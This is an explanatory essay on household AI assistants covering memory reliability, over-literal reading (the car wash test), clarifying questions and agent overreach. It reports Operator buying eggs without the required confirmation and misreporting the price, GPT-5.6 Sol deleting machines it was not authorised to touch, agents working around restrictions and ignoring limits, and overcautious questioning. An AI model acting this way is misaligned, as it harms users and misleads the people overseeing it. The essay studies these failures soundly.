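Asking the assistant what it has stored is better, but still unreliable. When Goel and colleagues did this, the setups scored between 66 and 84 percent for complete and accurate answers. They recommend letting users view and manage their memories directly. An assistant may also be wrong about where users can find their records. When Pogue asked Alexa+ how to see his command history, its directions did not match the app.

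The user should look for the stored entry itself. According to Popular Science, ChatGPT displays a "Memory updated" message with a link to the saved memories when it saves something. Techlomedia's *ChatGPT Gets Smarter Memory and a New Page* (2026) reports that the June upgrade added a page for managing what ChatGPT remembers. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says it doesn't remember every detail from them. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

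An old address needs the same check. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, explains that deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, so the user has to delete the memory itself. Product updates can also change how an assistant uses saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that a new summary feature disrupted saved memories they had relied on as fixed settings.

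Even a saved entry may be wrong, so it needs to be checked. Amazon suggests asking Alexa+ to remember a frequent-flyer number, but the reviewer in TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* needed at least four tries to record one. The reviewer blamed the assistant's speech recognition, and a single wrong digit would make the number useless.

A correct entry in the saved memories shows that the software stored the fact, but the assistant may still not use it. The user can test this by starting a new conversation and asking, "If I ordered dog food today, where would you send it?" A correct answer is encouraging, but she should still check the address on the order before she pays.

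## Over-literal execution: following the words and missing the purpose

An assistant can have every instruction and saved fact it needs in its context window and still do the wrong thing, because people leave much of what they mean unsaid. If a woman with a book on her lap says "it's too dark to read", anyone sitting next to the lamp would turn it on, even though she hasn't asked them to. An assistant that replied "Yes, the sun set at 4:20" would have missed that she wanted more light.

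### How people understand more than the words

Paul Grice gave the classic account of this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in conversation normally follow a cooperative principle, by which each says what their shared purpose calls for at that point. His maxims for doing this fall under four headings. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

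In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the answer only gives the garage's location, but it would be irrelevant if the garage were closed or had no petrol, so the man concludes that he can probably fill up there. Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it.

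A listener could work out the remark about the dark room in much the same way:

1. She said that it is too dark to read, and everyone in the room can see that it is dark.
2. As a piece of news the remark would be pointless, so if she is being cooperative, she has some other reason for making it.
3. She is holding a book, and the listener is next to a lamp. Each of them knows that the other knows this.
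4. She therefore probably wants the lamp on.

People do this without noticing the steps. They also notice when a speaker cancels the implied request. If the speaker says "it's too dark to read, so I'm going to bed", the lamp should stay off. An assistant that turned on a light whenever someone mentioned the dark would get this wrong.

Grice also listed what a listener needs in order to work out an implicature: the ordinary meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both people have all of this and know that they do.

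### What a model has in place of a shared situation

Language models handle the ordinary meaning of words well, but they get their background knowledge from patterns in text. Text often omits obvious facts because writers who follow the maxim of quantity leave out what their readers already know. For example, many articles recommend walking short distances, but probably very few explain that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

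A model's closest equivalent to the cooperative principle comes from further training, in which people or other programs rate its answers and highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. This teaches the model a good deal about being helpful. But a rater usually doesn't see the room, car or inbox that the user's request is about, and a program can check whether a reply has three paragraphs far more easily than whether it served the user's purpose.

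The product has to supply the rest. To turn on the right lamp, an assistant needs information about which room the speaker is in and which lamps are there. Alexa+ can use this kind of information, as it did when it started the fan after the Consumer Reports reviewer remarked that his bathroom was damp. Siri AI sent a hungry Pogue to a vending machine inside a locked building. It used his location and the words "closest food", but it either lacked the information that he couldn't get in or didn't use it.

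In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, researcher Marina Danilevsky describes user intent as what someone means when they ask for something, and says that understanding it depends mostly on personalisation and experience. A friend who knows that you never walk anywhere in the rain can use that to interpret your request, but an assistant has only the information about you that the software put in its context window.

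### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. Then he asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question spread quickly, and in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports the results of asking each model ten times. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Five models chose driving, the correct answer, all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 never chose it. The other 15 varied from run to run, including GPT-5, which was right seven times.

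Most of the wrong answers recommended walking on the grounds that it saves fuel over such a short distance and is better for the environment. Some came very close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving in an earlier single run, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

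People don't always get the question right either. Wunderlich's employer, Opper, had a polling company ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5 percent chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but a reader of Pogue's newsletter commented that their father once walked to the car wash and noticed the problem only when he got there. Opper sells access to AI models and tools for supplying them with context, so it has an interest in showing that models need help, but it published the data from every run.

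Danilevsky said the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet, but later polls suggest otherwise. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll that includes newer models, got 36 votes for walking and 13 for driving. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 voted to drive. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted to walk, as did Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right all ten times in the earlier test. Three of the 13 votes for driving came with reasons unrelated to washing the car, for example that walking 50 metres would be physically demanding.

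That poll is weak evidence about any one model. Each model answered only once, and GPT-5.4 pro and a small Qwen model gave almost identical explanations, so some answers may not have come from the model named beside them. In a smaller poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose driving, while Claude Fable 5 chose walking and suggested dropping off the keys. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.5 switched back to walking and Claude Opus 4.8 again chose driving. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore has the best record of the newer models, but it is based on only two answers. Nobody appears to have published repeated runs for the latest models.

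The models that answered "walk" read Kévin's last sentence as a question about distance and gave too little weight to his statement that he wanted to wash his car. Because that statement was part of his question, "walk" is not, strictly speaking, a literal reading of it. A household assistant could make the same mistake by suggesting carbonara in response to "I'm making dinner for Anna, who's vegan, so find me the quickest pasta recipe".

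### When nobody mentions washing the car

Pogue asked Alexa+, "A car wash is 50 feet away. Should I walk or drive?" It told him to walk. When he objected that he wouldn't have his car to wash, it answered, "Drive then." Pogue counted this as a failure and said that Siri, Claude and ChatGPT all get the question right, but he didn't give their answers.

Pogue never said that he wanted to wash a car, but most people would assume it, for the reason Grice gives. If he only wanted advice about covering 50 feet, the kind of building would be irrelevant, so mentioning a car wash suggests that it matters. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* makes this argument about the fuller version of the question and lists the defaults that a listener should assume: the user is with the car, the car can be driven, and the user wants to wash it at the nearby car wash.

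An implicature is a good guess, but this one could be wrong. Pogue might have worked at the car wash or left his umbrella there, and in either case walking would be the right answer.

A third version falls between the two. *The Carwash Test*, a different blog, replaced the stated purpose with "My car is dirty" and tried the question on nine AI systems in twenty runs. Roughly half failed. Its published rules give each system a fresh chat and count only the first answer. A dirty car makes the purpose of the trip fairly plain, so these failures count against the systems more than Pogue's counts against Alexa+.

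So Pogue's question was partly to blame for the answer he got. It fairly tested whether Alexa+ can guess a likely purpose, but not whether it can follow a stated one. The best answer would probably have covered both cases in one sentence, such as "Drive if you're washing the car, otherwise walk." That would have been quicker than asking him why he was going, and Chris Hay, also of IBM, thinks assistants that kept asking such questions would get annoying very quickly.

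### Does the purpose change the answer?

A model could pass the car wash test by answering "drive" to every question about driving. To rule this out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked questions in pairs. One version has an unstated requirement, such as having the car at the car wash, and the other removes it with a small change, such as the user only wanting to buy a gift card there. A model that understands the purpose should change its answer from one version to the other.

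They first looked inside the choice itself, using seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. For each distance $d$, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated a score

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for trips to a car wash and for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. What they found instead was roughly

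$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number that stays about the same at all distances. The need for the car made driving somewhat more likely, but the distance still mattered almost as much as it did for coffee.

Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance it scored 4.9, which lowered the odds to about 130 to 1 but still favoured walking. The shortest tested distance at which the model favoured driving to the car wash was 2 kilometres.

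Only one of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the original question. It did so because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which required models to give a reason, the same model chose driving in one of ten runs.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right answer because a lamp is light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which nearly all of them agreed. Ten models answered each version seven times, and the table gives results for five of the models. The last column is the difference between the other two, so a model that took the requirement into account exactly when it applied would score 100.

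| | Chose the careful option when the requirement applied | Chose it when the requirement did not apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

These good scores suggest that the car wash question understates how well models handle unstated requirements. The human score is somewhat inflated, since the same ratings decided which questions stayed in the test. More surprisingly, all ten models made the car wash mistake less often than the opposite mistake, which is acting on requirements that do not apply. This is like taking the car to the car wash when you only want to buy a gift card.

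The original problem persists, though. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models together chose correctly in 73 percent of cases, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

A harder test produced much lower scores. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests were full of numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time. Eight models scored below 30 percent, and scores were lower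 on requests with more numbers.

Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until they fooled a strong model, so these figures do not estimate how often assistants fail in daily life. The effect of including numbers in a request is more informative. A user who asks how to fit five errands into 90 minutes, and gives a driving time for each, may get a tidy schedule that puts the pharmacy stop after closing time.

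### Missing knowledge or exact compliance

Models may fail this way because their training never taught them basic facts, such as that washing a car requires the car to be there. Another possible explanation is that developers have trained them to do exactly what a request says, so they miss its purpose.

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the wrong answers to the car wash question. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. After a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. In the condition with no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. The follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the model could not have used the hint without knowing what happens at a car wash.

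In some conditions, the model received facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. In others, it was instructed to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, before answering.

| What the model received with the question | First answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
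| The role and the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

Making the model state the task helped far more than giving it facts. With the role and the four steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in all three failures. The rest of the answer followed from that description. This is one question and one model, but missing knowledge doesn't easily explain the result.

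Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by returning to questions that models had failed and asking only about the underlying fact. Four models then answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. However, the researchers did this only for cases in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway. They left out the cases in which it had noticed nothing, where missing knowledge is most likely. Missing knowledge may therefore still explain some failures on the more obscure traps.

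The best evidence of excessive compliance comes from cases in which a model noticed the problem and carried on. These made up 13.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 44 percent of those from GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86 percent of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes answers in which it recognised the trap and declined. With those included, the rate is about 56 percent for GLM-5.1 and 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, so compliance is a more serious problem in some models than in others.

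Two findings count against compliance as a general explanation. All ten models in Li and colleagues' test acted on requirements that were absent, which models trained to stick to the words should not do. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8 percent of Wu and colleagues' traps, compared with 44.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes the newer model as reading prompts more literally. Opus 4.7 is also more capable, which may have hidden some harm from literal reading.

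The results fit a third explanation better. The models usually have the relevant knowledge, and it does affect their answers, but a prominent detail such as "50 metres" can outweigh it. None of these experiments measured how much training for compliance contributes, which would require a developer to test the same model on paired questions before and after that training.

### The letter and the purpose in developers' rules

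Developers want their models to respect both the wording of an instruction and its purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, asks it to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

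Some newer models tend to follow instructions more literally than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned developers that this was true of GPT-4.1, whereas earlier models had guessed more freely at what people meant. It also warned that a model told it must call a tool before every reply may make up values for the call when the user hasn't supplied them. Anthropic's notes on Claude Opus 4.7 similarly warned developers that prompts written for older models might now produce unexpected results.

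There are good reasons for this shift. A developer who writes "never send a message without confirmation" needs the model to ask every time, and a model that guesses freely at intentions may treat an urgent message as an exception. Similarly, if a user says "ask me before deleting anything", an assistant that reads the rule loosely might delete obvious spam without asking. But an assistant that reads it strictly might ask 400 separate questions about 400 newsletters, when the user would have been happy to approve a list.

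Li and colleagues found that instructions meant to prevent literalism can easily cause the opposite mistake, acting on requirements that don't apply. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions that must hold before the user's goal could be achieved, its score hardly changed when a requirement applied, but the rate at which it acted on absent requirements rose by about 5 points. Another instruction asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, which raised DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessary caution by 31 points. Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference on the paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model in the main analysis produced a clear improvement, of 4 points.

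This casts doubt on the more optimistic results. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible greatly increased how many traps models avoided. But every request in their test contained a trap, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score. Jo's experiment has the same gap, because it included no trip where walking was the right answer.

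A fix can also stop working inside a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs when the four-step instruction was the only one it had. When the researchers put that instruction inside a long prompt like those in commercial products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one version of the prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. Household assistants also run on long prompts full of tool descriptions and rules, so a good result in a bare test may not carry over to household use.

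Users can reduce the problem by stating requirements that seem obvious. When Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the requirement, such as the couch being far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher and GPT-OSS-120B 12 points higher than with an irrelevant clause of the same length. Models that seldom missed the requirement gained little. In everyday requests, users can do this by including the reason. An assistant has much less to infer from "cancel tomorrow's meetings because I'm ill, but keep the doctor" than from "cancel everything tomorrow".

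## Acting on a guess and doing more than was asked

When a user says "cancel everything tomorrow" without giving a reason, the assistant can ask what she means, act on a guess, or decline. It has the same choice with any underspecified request, meaning one that leaves out something the assistant needs to act correctly, such as which lamp, which Anna or which emails.

### When a question is worth its cost

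Suppose the assistant's best guess is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the user $C$, and a question costs her $q$. Guessing costs her $pC$ on average, so asking pays when

$$pC > q$$

In both cases below, the guess has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the question takes 10 seconds to hear and answer.

| Request | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
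|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the lamp", in a room with two lamps | 5 seconds to undo | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | Act |
| "Delete the old emails from the school" | 30 minutes to repair | 180 seconds | 10 seconds | Ask |

At this error rate, asking saves time on average if a mistake takes more than 100 seconds to fix. For the emails, asking would save time even if only one guess in a hundred were wrong, because repairs would still average 18 seconds per guess.

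The rule assumes that asking always prevents a wrong guess, but the assistant may ask something vague, or the user may answer without thinking. If a question prevents only a fraction $r$ of the wrong guesses, asking is worthwhile when $rpC > q$. In the email example, a question that works half the time still saves 90 seconds on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures how useful a question is by how far the exchange shifts a model's probability towards what the user wants.

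The rule also works only if someone is there to answer. If the assistant is sorting mail while the user is asleep, it can leave any emails it is unsure about where they are and ask in the morning. Declining part of a job like this makes sense when a delay would do little harm and a mistake would do a lot. Declining is also right when nobody could carry out the request as stated.

### Whether current models ask

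Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. That range may be inflated, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5 percent of the time. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

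People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous references and acted on a guess instead, although some of the ambiguities caused trouble later. Language models sometimes asked. Guessing may have been reasonable, since mistakes in that setting mostly seem to have meant extra work.

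*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to household use. It has 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Each task requires the agent to clear up an ambiguity, report that something is impossible, or get approval, and some require more than one. In one task, the user wants a workout note attached to an email, but there are two such notes. In another, the user's brother has sent money for shopping, but the amount doesn't match the prices because he forgot to list an item. Another language model simulated the user and was given only the missing facts.

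The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6 percent of the tasks, and one using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8 percent. The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose to 78.1 percent when it had all the missing facts from the start and fell to 12.8 percent when the simulated user refused to help. Much of the difficulty therefore came from getting information from the user rather than from operating the apps.

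Asking more questions did not always help. In failed tasks, the agents asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they asked were necessary. Some agents made up the missing fact. Others asked such vague questions that the user couldn't help, or got a good answer and then broke an earlier requirement.

### Missing goals and missing limits

An agent is more likely to ask for clarification when it hasn't been told the goal than when it hasn't been told a limit on what it may do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computing tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, and removed certain details or made them vague. They ran five models in four agent programs, totaling 20,160 runs.

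| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits (stated, but vaguely) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any stated limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is harsh, because agents were judged on limits that the request never mentioned. The row above it is better evidence, because those agents had a vague version of the rules. They finished nearly as many tasks as usual but broke the intended limits in more than half of the runs.

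An agent tends to stop and ask when the goal is missing, but it can keep working without knowing the limits. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with full answers. Success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the limits were missing, mainly because the agents seldom asked about limits.

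How often agents asked for clarification also depended on the program running the model. They asked in 26.6 percent of the underspecified runs in a program called NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. The same model may therefore ask more often in one product than in another.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, showed a similar pattern. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details such as the place or period from research questions and tested three agents on them. Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met fewer of the user's original needs, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. Someone who asks about heat pump grants without naming a country could therefore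 get a well-sourced report about the wrong country.

Stating an assumption did not prevent the reports from losing quality. In three of four comparisons, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports from agents that had not noticed the request was vague, perhaps because agents noticed only the vaguest requests. But a stated assumption at least gives the reader a chance to catch the mistake.

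Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of theirs. An instruction to ask more would help the Gemini models but make GPT-5.2 more annoying.

### Why rating single answers can reward guessing

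Suppose a user says "book the Italian place", but there are two, and the model guesses the right one 60 percent of the time. If a rater during training sees only the next reply and gives 1 point for the right booking and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. Asking which restaurant the user meant earns 0, even if it would lead to the right booking one turn later.

If the rater scores the whole conversation and deducts 0.1 points for the trouble of answering the question, asking earns 0.9 points, more than the guess. In general, asking scores higher under this scheme when the chance of a wrong guess is larger than the deduction. This is the ask-or-act rule with the loss from a mistake set to 1.

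Raters who don't know which restaurant the user meant can make the problem worse, because a confident booking at either one may look correct to them. Su and Cardie argue that rewards for helpful-looking answers teach models not to point out ambiguities they can recognise. Their experiment did not test this. Testing it would require comparing the same models before and after such training.

### Training models to ask

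Simply telling a model to ask doesn't work well, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore uses one reward for the quality of the question and another for the decision to ask. The first measures how much the user's reply $u$ raises the probability of the correct answer $a$ to a request $x$, according to a separate model that does not change during training:

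$$G = \log p(a \mid x, u) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

A reply that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a gain of about 1.4, and a useless reply gives about 0. The other reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model can't do well by asking every time.

Other training results look promising. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6 percent of vague requests and correctly judged whether a question was necessary for 83.95 percent of all requests, vague or clear. Some comparison methods asked questions roughly as often but judged the need much less accurately, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5 on programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

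Li and colleagues' method needs examples with a known correct answer and a label for ambiguity. These examples are easy to produce for quiz questions but harder for a family's calendar, where only the family knows what "the usual time" means.

### The eggs that nobody ordered

An assistant overreaches when it takes an action the user did not ask for or had ruled out, as OpenClaw did when it began deleting Summer Yue's email. This differs from a wrong guess, which is still an attempt to do what the user asked.

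In an early case from February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an OpenAI shopping agent that used its own web browser, and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, where his credit cards were saved. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator moved on to another service, Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app told him he had bought something.

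Operator chose eggs at $13.19 and paid a tip and fees for delivery, service, a bag and priority handling. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported $19.68.

Fowler hadn't told Operator not to buy anything, but asking it to find eggs implied that it shouldn't. OpenAI also explicitly required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The word "occasionally" suggests that the safeguard depended on the model's output and not on ordinary code.

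The Information reports that OpenAI has since unveiled Instant Checkout, which was meant to let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, then retreated from it five months later and began sending shoppers elsewhere. That leaves more of the purchase to the user, but the article presents the retreat as a sign of chaotic product development, not as a response to unapproved purchases. Other assistants still handle orders. Alexa+ had Pogue confirm his Uber before ordering it, and in Singh's test, Siri AI put groceries in a cart, a step before payment.

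OpenAI now trains its models to follow a written policy on which actions need confirmation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for that family of models, explains that the policy is in the system message, so OpenAI can update it quickly and developers can adapt it. This is more flexible than behavior fixed in training, but it still depends on the model following the policy.

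### Blind goal-directedness

Later in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this kind of failure more systematically. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) defines blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The researchers built 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and gave them to nine models. A language model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it finished. It agreed with human annotators 93.75 percent of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

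| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Shares agenda notes with colleagues, private notes included | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Runs one of two scripts because of its name and deletes all the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | Tries to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |

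Across all tasks, the agents set out to take the undesired action 80.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 95.5 percent. Two small models rarely completed the action, but only because they lacked the skill. Llama-3.2-11B set out to take it in 88.8 percent of tasks and completed it in 17.7 percent.

Some agents described the danger in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. One using o4-mini wrote that a command would let anyone read and change the user's files, recommended a safer command, and then typed the unsafe one. Another, using Claude Sonnet 4, called the 20,000-gigabyte request unrealistic but carried on because the user had asked for it.

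When the researchers told agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, the rate fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents do this in everyday tasks. Every task also had something wrong with it, so the test couldn't show whether the pause instruction made agents too cautious for ordinary work. All nine models tested are now old.

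### Over-eager action in 2026 models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rate stayed low. OpenAI had each model continue from the same points in recorded coding sessions by its own staff, then classified what the model did next. It attributes the behaviour to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, with the model assuming that an action is allowed unless clearly prohibited. System prompts that stressed persistence could strengthen the effect.

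In one case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A home assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it couldn't find the photo album a user wanted deleted and deleted one with a similar name instead.

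Two developers complained publicly that GPT-5.6 had irreversibly deleted their files. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged a handful of cases and explained that the model had mishandled the setting for a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder. This was more a mistake than overreach, but it did so much damage because the users had given the model full access to their computers.

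GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the company's tests. The first tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. On the second, a test of safety in computer use, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0 percent for Sol to 2.4 percent for Astra, according to the technology vendor Tenten.

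Anthropic's figures also improved, but they depend heavily on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, gives a failure rate of 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions, down from 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On another test, in which the model continued text already written for it, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time.

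Incidents have occurred elsewhere despite low rates on tests. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

This behaviour is hard to remove because persistence also makes an agent useful. If a restaurant's booking page fails to load, the user will be glad if the agent tries the restaurant's other site. But if the page asks for a deposit she hasn't approved, she will want the agent to stop. The agent has to work out whether an obstacle is a technical fault or a limit on what the user has authorised.

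### The case against constant confirmation

An obvious remedy is to make the assistant ask before every action. People usually object that this would make the assistant useless, and that users who see too many prompts learn to approve them without reading them.

The first half of the objection has good support. Fowler complained in the same column that Operator's constant pauses for information were one of its biggest limitations. If an assistant asked about each of 400 old emails separately, at 10 seconds each, the user would spend 67 minutes answering. In the earlier example, guessing leads to an average of only 3 minutes of repair. OpenAI now treats needless asking as a fault too. One of its test environments for GPT-5.6 checks whether agents ask for permission when the task is clear and no rule requires it.

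The second half is plausible, but none of the studies above measured how often people approve prompts without reading them. If they do, it is wrong to assume that asking a question settles what the user wants. Each prompt takes only a second, but it doesn't prevent mistakes, because the assistant receives approval for something the user hasn't read.

Both halves support asking fewer and better questions. The assistant can show all 400 emails in one list. Even if the user takes a minute to look through it, that is less than the 3 minutes she would lose on average to repairing mistakes. The software can also make mistakes easier to undo. If it moves the emails to a trash folder from which she can restore them in a minute, a 10 percent chance of error means she loses 6 seconds on average, and the assistant should go ahead without asking. Drafts and shopping carts work the same way.

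Software can also do some of the checking. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-Review for its coding agent Codex. According to The New Claw Times (2026), it replaces human approval of low-risk actions and reduces interruptions by a factor of 200. In the computer-use test that Tenten describes, Auto-Review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for Astra. An automatic reviewer probably catches an unrequested purchase more easily than a message to the wrong Anna, because it has no more information than the assistant about which Anna the user meant.

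The remaining actions, such as payments, sent messages and permanent deletions, are harmful if wrong and hard to reverse. Tenten recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, with a prompt that shows the target, scope and expected change. Fowler could have refused a prompt like "Pay Instacart $31.43 for a dozen eggs?" in a few seconds.

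## Wrong actions and false reports of success

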